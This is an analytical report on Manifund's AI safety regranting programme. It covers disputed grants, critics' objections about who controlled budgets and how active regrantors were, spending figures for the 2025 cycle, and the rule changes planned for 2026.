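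Each of his three poor fits cost $100,000 or more:

- Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for a confidential pilot of a new benchmark. Richardson disliked the secrecy, thought Epoch already had plenty of funders, and worried that AI companies could use new benchmarks to train more capable models.
- Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Safety & Society, a publishing platform that his own Center for AI Safety was setting up. It launched as AI Frontiers, with Hendrycks as editor-in-chief.
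- Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group working on AI risk management. Richardson thought its leaders might be too inexperienced for how fast they planned to grow.

None of these three grants seems to come from the 2023 round. Richardson dates the SaferAI grant to February 2025. The other two are undated, but Aschenbrenner told Manifund that he was excited by FrontierMath, a benchmark Epoch released in November 2024, and he had spent his 2023 budget long before then. AI Frontiers launched in spring 2025, and its grant plus the one for WMDP would have put Hendrycks over the 2023 limit of about $400,000.

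Aschenbrenner argued for the Epoch grant on the grounds that credible forecasts of when AI could automate AI research would help policymakers act. He acknowledged that Epoch had other money, but said none of it was for this project and that benchmarks are expensive to make. Hendrycks objected to Richardson's choice because AI Frontiers had been out for only two weeks. He thought the WMDP grant would be a fairer example, since it was similar and people had had time to see the result. Gleave stood by SaferAI as one of very few groups with any influence on European AI policy, and the only one he could think of in France. He added that it couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, which severely limited its options.

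Gleave's reply is the most convincing. Regranting is supposed to reach projects the main funders miss, and a group that can't turn to the largest funder is a good candidate even if it is growing too fast. Hendrycks is right that two weeks is too short to judge a publication, but Richardson's complaint was about a regrantor paying for his own project. A donor who admires the Center for AI Safety could give to it directly.

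Chen added that these weren't necessarily bad grants, only poor examples of what regranting does better than other kinds of funding. He saw four warning signs in them: a grant of $100,000 or more, an established recipient that already has a lot of money, a single regrantor, and a regrantor who is extremely busy. He qualified the last two, since most grants come from one regrantor and competent people tend to be busy.

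The signs don't separate Manifund's hits from its misses very well. WMDP, which Manifund now counts as a success, came from one busy regrantor, cost $190,000 and had an established organisation behind it. Later fundraising doesn't separate them either, because by that measure Epoch also looks like a hit. In 2026, Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch with $68 million over three years, more than twice what it had given in the previous four.

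### How many grants failed?

Manifund's reviews don't cover the outcomes of all 54 grants made in 2023. Chen and Weinberg describe highlights. Becker lists all eight of his grants but mostly discusses his decisions. He notes that the recipient of one grant, $2,500 for a forecasting site, hadn't yet claimed the money. Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, lists 331 grants from every year with their amounts and the regrantors' reasons, but not their results. Some, but not all, grantees have posted final reports on their own pages.

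For the 2026 appeal, a staff member asked Anthropic's Claude to rank the best grants in retrospect, and used its top five and its eighth choice as the six hits. Leaving out WMDP, the hits cover six projects and about $550,000, or 29% of what regrantors gave in 2023. Perez's projects account for another 21%. The remaining half or so of the money went to more than forty projects, a few of which have partial reports. By the time of Manifund's first review, for example, Lantern Bioworks had obtained its modified bacterium and begun giving it to people, including Chen and Weinberg.

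Manifund's defence is that a few successes can justify a programme. If those successes depended on the grants, this argument can show that the money was worth spending, but not that regrantors choose better than other funders, who have successes of their own and often backed the same projects. SFF, for example, also funded Timaeus, Apollo and Neuronpedia.

In *Quick thoughts on Manifund's application to Open Philanthropy*, Sempere suggested a more direct test in 2023, which was to compare the value of the grants that Manifund, EA Funds (which includes the LTFF), SFF and Open Philanthropy made that year and see whether any clear differences emerged. He disclosed that Manifund had given him a $50,000 budget. Manifund's later reviews don't include this comparison. It would take a fair amount of work, because it would mean looking at each funder's ordinary grants as well as its famous ones, and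 dividing the credit for projects that several had funded.

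## What did critics object to, and what changed in later rounds?

Critics of the 2023 round mostly objected to who controlled the money. The first complaints appeared in the comments on the launch post, before anyone could judge the grants.

### Should the founders have had budgets?

An anonymous commenter on Manifund's launch post asked why Weinberg, the founder's girlfriend, had $50,000 to give away. She was young and had no record as a grantmaker, and the commenter wondered whether "corrupt" was too strong a word.

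Chen replied that they had married the month before. He had first hired Weinberg for six weeks to build the site for Scott Alexander's grants contest, after checking with Alexander and the charity's advisers, and then kept her on full time. He said they held budgets mainly so that the people building the site would have to use it, and that staff make the grants at every other effective altruism funder.

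Weinberg conceded more, agreeing that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker and saying she had at first told Chen she didn't want a budget. But making grants had already led her to change the questions regrantors answer in their write-ups, how funding targets work, and how the site displays projects that still need money. She also thought her grants were better than leaving the $50,000 in a bank account. That argument is weak, because other people could have spent the money. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* described a waiting list of qualified regrantors and about one strong new application a week.

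Some commenters accepted the reason for the budgets but not the amount. Linchuan Zhang, a grantmaker who had earlier funded Manifold Markets, thought nobody would learn much from giving away $50, but was sympathetic to a budget of $5,000 or $10,000. Chen answered that $10,000 pays for a month or two of someone's salary, so it would cover only one grant. Another commenter suggested making each grant a fifth of the size, with play money for the rest, and asked what it would imply about Manifold, where people bet play money, if this didn't produce realistic behaviour. Zhang defended real money better, and argued that applicants won't treat questions about a pretend grant as seriously as questions about a real one.

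The critics were probably right about the amount. Chen's best-known grant was $2,500 to Neuronpedia, and $10,000 would have funded four grants of that size.

One commenter said that the anonymous donor, D, was the person with standing to object, and Weinberg said that she and Chen had told D in advance. That does little to settle the objection, because D's money didn't pay for these two budgets. They came from the pool that Manifund funded itself, mostly with general support from SFF. A charity can usually spend general support as it likes, and there is no sign that Manifund broke a promise.

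Manifund didn't change its approach to this. Its public dashboard lists 30 grants from Chen in the 2025 cycle, worth about $92,000, nearly twice his 2023 budget. Weinberg has since left the staff, and Manifund included her in its 2026 list of people it would like as regrantors, this time mentioning the marriage.

### Did the regrantors all know the same people?

Another commenter, Gideon, argued that regrantors find projects through people they know, so a group with similar networks will find similar projects. He could see no regrantors from Africa or Latin America and few from Asia. He also wanted more women, more people from the humanities and perhaps a sceptic of the movement's focus on the long-term future.

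One regrantor replied that they did live in Latin America, but that this had "basically no effect" on what they funded. This partly supports Gideon's point, since someone can move abroad and keep the same contacts. Manifund's staff agreed that the group was "extremely US/Bay Area-centric" and were disappointed to have so few people from Britain. The staff lived in San Francisco and had recruited people they knew.

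In its 2025 announcement, Manifund said it wanted regrantors to cover Washington, London and China as well as the Bay Area. Some of the money did go further afield. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, and Kidd paid for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference. But the 2026 list has only one name under "people with interesting networks", a student on leave to work at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Manifund admits it needs more people in this category.

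### Were the regrantors active, and were they good choices?

In 2025, a critic on LessWrong complained that many of the best regrantors seemed inactive and that some choices of regrantor were very questionable. The critic objected to Aschenbrenner and to Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, whose ideas about strategy the critic found "terrifyingly bad".

Chen said Manifund was less pessimistic about AI than the critic and less keen on pausing AI development, but had also helped the campaign group PauseAI receive money from SFF. He asked the critic to judge regrantors by their grants. He thought Aschenbrenner's had been pretty good, and Besiroglu hadn't made any yet. The critic had looked at Aschenbrenner's grants and thought they weren't awful, but saw large sums going to people who already had plenty of money.

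It is fair to judge regrantors by their grants, but this isn't possible for those who make none. The dashboard, which runs to June 2026, shows no grants from Besiroglu, Lisa Thiergart or Aidan O'Gara, three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025. The dashboard doesn't include reasons, so they may have given up their budgets. Chen agreed in the same exchange that regrantors were less active than he would like.

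Manifund still says that being controversial shouldn't disqualify a regrantor, since regranting is partly meant to fund a wider range of ideas. The 2026 list includes Aschenbrenner and many other past regrantors. Manifund says it is happy with every one of them, "possibly excepting Qualy the Lightbulb", a pseudonymous regrantor who withdrew in August 2023. If almost everyone is welcome back, it's hard to see how a regrantor would lose their budget because of a poor record.

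### Would a central funder do better?

Nathan Young, who later became an evaluator for the funding platform Lightcone Commons, made a more basic objection in 2023. He expected Manifund to get worse results on average than Open Philanthropy, which could plan its grants centrally. He wanted Manifund to work, but thought clever mechanisms rarely beat bureaucratic ones. He compared it to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor people cash and lets them decide how to use it. GiveWell, by contrast, researches charities and recommends the few it thinks do the most good per dollar. Young did expect Manifund to grow easily and to give people more dignity and control.

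Some people ask why they should use part-time grantmakers when full-time ones exist. Manifund answered in its 2026 appeal that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." One person can only know so many people and subjects, so a newcomer may spot a few good projects that a professional misses. Manifund added that finding more regrantors is easier than hiring and managing more foundation staff.

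Young and Manifund could both be right. Young was talking about averages, whereas a donor with another $100,000 to give should care about what the next grants will achieve. But Manifund's argument only covers each regrantor's first $100,000. In the 2025 cycle, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave about $450,000 and Becker about $350,000, together 40% of the money. Becker had worried in 2023 that a regrantor's later grants would be much worse than the first few. Manifund could reply that these two had earned larger budgets by choosing well, but that is a different argument and needs evidence about their later grants.

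The alternatives to Manifund have changed too. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the LTFF made only 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million, after years of making 100 to 200. That left more small projects for regrantors to find. By November 2026, however, the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, with decisions in five days on average. SFF also had about 40 people with budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. Donors who want to fund small projects quickly now have options besides Manifund.

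### Did applicants know their odds?

The LessWrong critic also thought applicants couldn't tell how hard it was to get money on Manifund. Chen replied that the bar was about the same as at other AI safety funders, and that anyone could see on the home page which projects had received money.

The critic estimated that about two thirds of the projects on Manifund were unfunded, which was better than they had expected. They also objected that there was "a good chance" nobody with a budget would assess an application on Manifund, whereas at other funders someone with the power to fund it does. The critic suggested publishing the share of their requested funding that projects tend to get, and explaining on the application form how regrantors find proposals.

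Chen also said in his reply that many grants had historically gone out in the last months of the year, as the programme came to an end. The critic pointed out that applicants' chances therefore rose at a time they couldn't predict. Someone with a good project who applied in March might have given up in June, before their chances improved.

Manifund has since published applicants' odds for a different funding round. In 2026 it housed grantmaking.ai, a $1 million round that funded 33 projects out of 581 applications, or about one in 18, with an average grant of $30,303. These figures don't apply to regranting, where regrantors also find projects themselves, but they are the kind of information the critic wanted.

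### What happened in 2024?

Manifund says it has run AI safety regranting every year since 2023, but it has published much less about the 2024 round than the first. The terms of the two rounds seem to have been similar. Just after the 2024 round ended, Richardson described budgets of $50,000 to $400,000, and Manifund's regranting page from March 2025 quotes Aschenbrenner and Gleave, two of D's original choices.

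The size of the round is harder to establish. A Manifund employee wrote in 2024 that the charity would earn $75,000 in commission for another regranting round, the same as for the first. At a 5% commission, this implies a round of about $1.5 million. An automated fact-check in Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program* (2026) adds up the individual budgets and gets about $1.575 million, though the claim it was checking was $1.4 million.

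Manifund seems to have distributed less than that. The dashboard lists $5.1 million for all regranting up to mid-2026, including $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle. Subtracting that $2.0 million and 2023's $1.9 million leaves roughly $1.2 million for January 2024 to March 2025. Some of it, such as Hendrycks's $190,000 grant in January 2024, may belong to the first round.

The three grants that Richardson thought were a poor fit for regranting totalled $550,000. If all three date from this period, they made up nearly half of the period's spending. Manifund announced a preference for smaller grants in 2025, which may therefore reflect its experience in 2024 as much as in 2023.

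By March 2025, Manifund also had a written rule about conflicts of interest. Regrantors could sometimes fund projects they advised or were otherwise involved in, but staff would review those grants more strictly, and regrantors generally couldn't pay their own salaries. The rule could allow grants like the one Hendrycks made to his own organisation's publishing platform.

### What changed in 2025?

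Manifund had raised $2.25 million when it announced its 2025 regrantors. Each would get at least $100,000, whereas in 2023 regrantors got either $50,000 or up to $400,000. A larger minimum made sense because Becker had found $50,000 too little for the most exciting suggestions he received.

Manifund now wanted regrantors to make small early grants of $5,000 to $50,000. A regrantor can fund one of these alone, which avoids "funder chicken", where each funder waits for another to pay. The recipient is also less likely to have other funders. Manifund said that organisations that have raised $1 million or more aren't small and should already be known to Open Philanthropy. As a warning, it said that Hubinger's grant to MATS, though a success, was less exciting than his grants to the people he mentored there.

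Manifund ideally wanted regrantors to spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants, which addresses the complaint that the famous people D chose had been too busy. It also sought people who come across projects in their ordinary work, such as managers, because they may need less extra time to find them.

Manifund mostly avoided existing grantmakers because they could find money for good projects without its help. Chen had already given this reason in 2023, so it was not a new lesson. O'Gara, who worked at the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, was an exception. Longview rarely considered grants under $200,000, and Manifund hoped O'Gara would make smaller ones that Longview couldn't.

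The 5% that Manifund asked large donors to contribute to its costs wasn't new either. Manifund earned $75,000 for the 2023 round, which was 5% of D's $1.5 million. Subtracting that from D's gift would leave $1.425 million, close to the $1.4 million pool that the large regrantors shared. Regrantors, who have been volunteers since 2023, don't receive any of the fee. Lightcone Commons also charges 5%, but gives two percentage points of it to the people who evaluate applications.

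### Did the new rules work?

Regrantors spent $2.0 million of the $2.1 million budget in the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Eight gave about $80,000 to $120,000 each, so most participants seem to have used roughly a full budget. That is a clear improvement on 2023, when several large regrantors still had plenty of money left near the end.

The average grant was about $13,600, and half the 146 grants were for about $6,000 or less. Based on the dashboard's rounded amounts, 86 grants fell within the preferred range of $5,000 to $50,000, 54 were smaller, and six were larger. Those six accounted for about a third of the money.

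| Quarter | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 44 | $480,000 | 24% |
| July–September 2025 | 25 | $260,000 | 13% |
| October–December 2025 | 30 | $400,000 | 20% |
| January–March 2026 | 20 | $582,000 | 29% |
| April–June 2026 | 27 | $261,000 | 13% |

In 2025 there was no last-minute rush like the one in 2023. The final quarter was one of the two quietest, and December accounted for only about a tenth of the money. The likely reason is that December wasn't a hard deadline, since regrantors gave out more than 40% of their eventual total after the year ended. This seems a better arrangement, although applicants who knew the old pattern and waited for December would have been disappointed.

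Most of the spending in early 2026 went to Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. It received $365,000 from five regrantors in February, or 18% of the cycle's total. Nanda gave $200,000, Perez $100,000, Alexandra Bates $50,000, Lauren Mangla $10,000 and Kidd $5,000.

This doesn't fit the preference for small, early grants. Two of the five grants were well above $50,000, and Forethought wasn't a new project seeking its first funding. Perez wrote that its work had been among the biggest influences on his own safety research. It fits other parts of the advice better, because Nanda had asked Forethought to apply and several people independently thought it deserved money. Bates also thought it was "at least somewhat funding constrained". Ozzie Gooen had argued in 2023 that sizeable organisations are generally better to support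 than tiny ones, and on that view a grant to Forethought may be better than the usual small, early grant. But if a donor gave to the programme to seed new projects, nearly a fifth of the money went to something else.

Forethought was one of several large recipients. The eight best-funded projects received $1.1 million between them, more than half the total. Lyptus was young, and Manifund wanted more projects outside the usual places. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was well established when it received $135,000, but two of its donors said it struggled to get money from the usual funders. In effect, the 2025 programme made many very small grants and a few big ones to organisations that regrantors already admired.

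### What is different in 2026?

Manifund's first plan for 2026 depended on how much it raised. With $2 million, 10 to 15 regrantors would each start with $100,000 and get more if they made exciting grants. With $5 million, 15 proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. Manifund later listed 34 candidates and said that if it raised $2 million, it would love to give each of them $50,000. This would cost $1.7 million and leave about $300,000 for top-ups, before any fee.

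Top-ups address one of the clearest problems of 2023, when Manifund couldn't move D's unspent money to more eager regrantors. Smaller starting budgets let Manifund hold back some money until it sees which regrantors are active. The problem could return, though, because donors can still give to specific regrantors or nominate their own.

Manifund also wants employees of AI companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets. It says many of its best regrantors have worked at these companies and had good taste but little cash, and can now afford to contribute. The change mainly responds to this new money rather than to lessons from 2023, although people may choose more carefully when spending some of their own money. Other funders are warier of industry money. The Astralis Foundation, for example, takes none from major AI companies or their employees.

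People with at least $50,000 to donate can also become regrantors using only their own money. Manifund offers to handle the agreements and payments, including grants to individuals, which are awkward to make from the charitable accounts many wealthy donors use. In 2023, Manifund mostly waited for people to post proposals, and then complained about the work of screening them. It now also plans to look for applicants itself, perhaps by paying scouts or using AI to search a database of everyone in the field.

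Manifund is no longer reluctant to invite professional grantmakers. It now wants people from the large funders Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, because even they come across projects that are too small or strange for their employers. The exception it made for O'Gara is now general policy, even though the dashboard lists no grants from O'Gara's budget.

There are few results so far. Manifund moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects across its whole site between January and 1 November 2026. Of that, $2.77 million came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a separate fund that makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund's running total for regranting alone rose from $5.1 million in the summer to $5.64 million by late 2026, so regrantors probably gave about $500,000 over that period, if both figures count the same things.

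The most detailed early figures come from the Falcon Fund, which Abramovitch has led on Manifund since April 2026. It has $500,000 for grants, mostly of $25,000 to $150,000, and aims to decide on each proposal within a week. By 1 November it had attracted 17 proposals and $272,000 in contributions, and three projects had received $163,000 of that.
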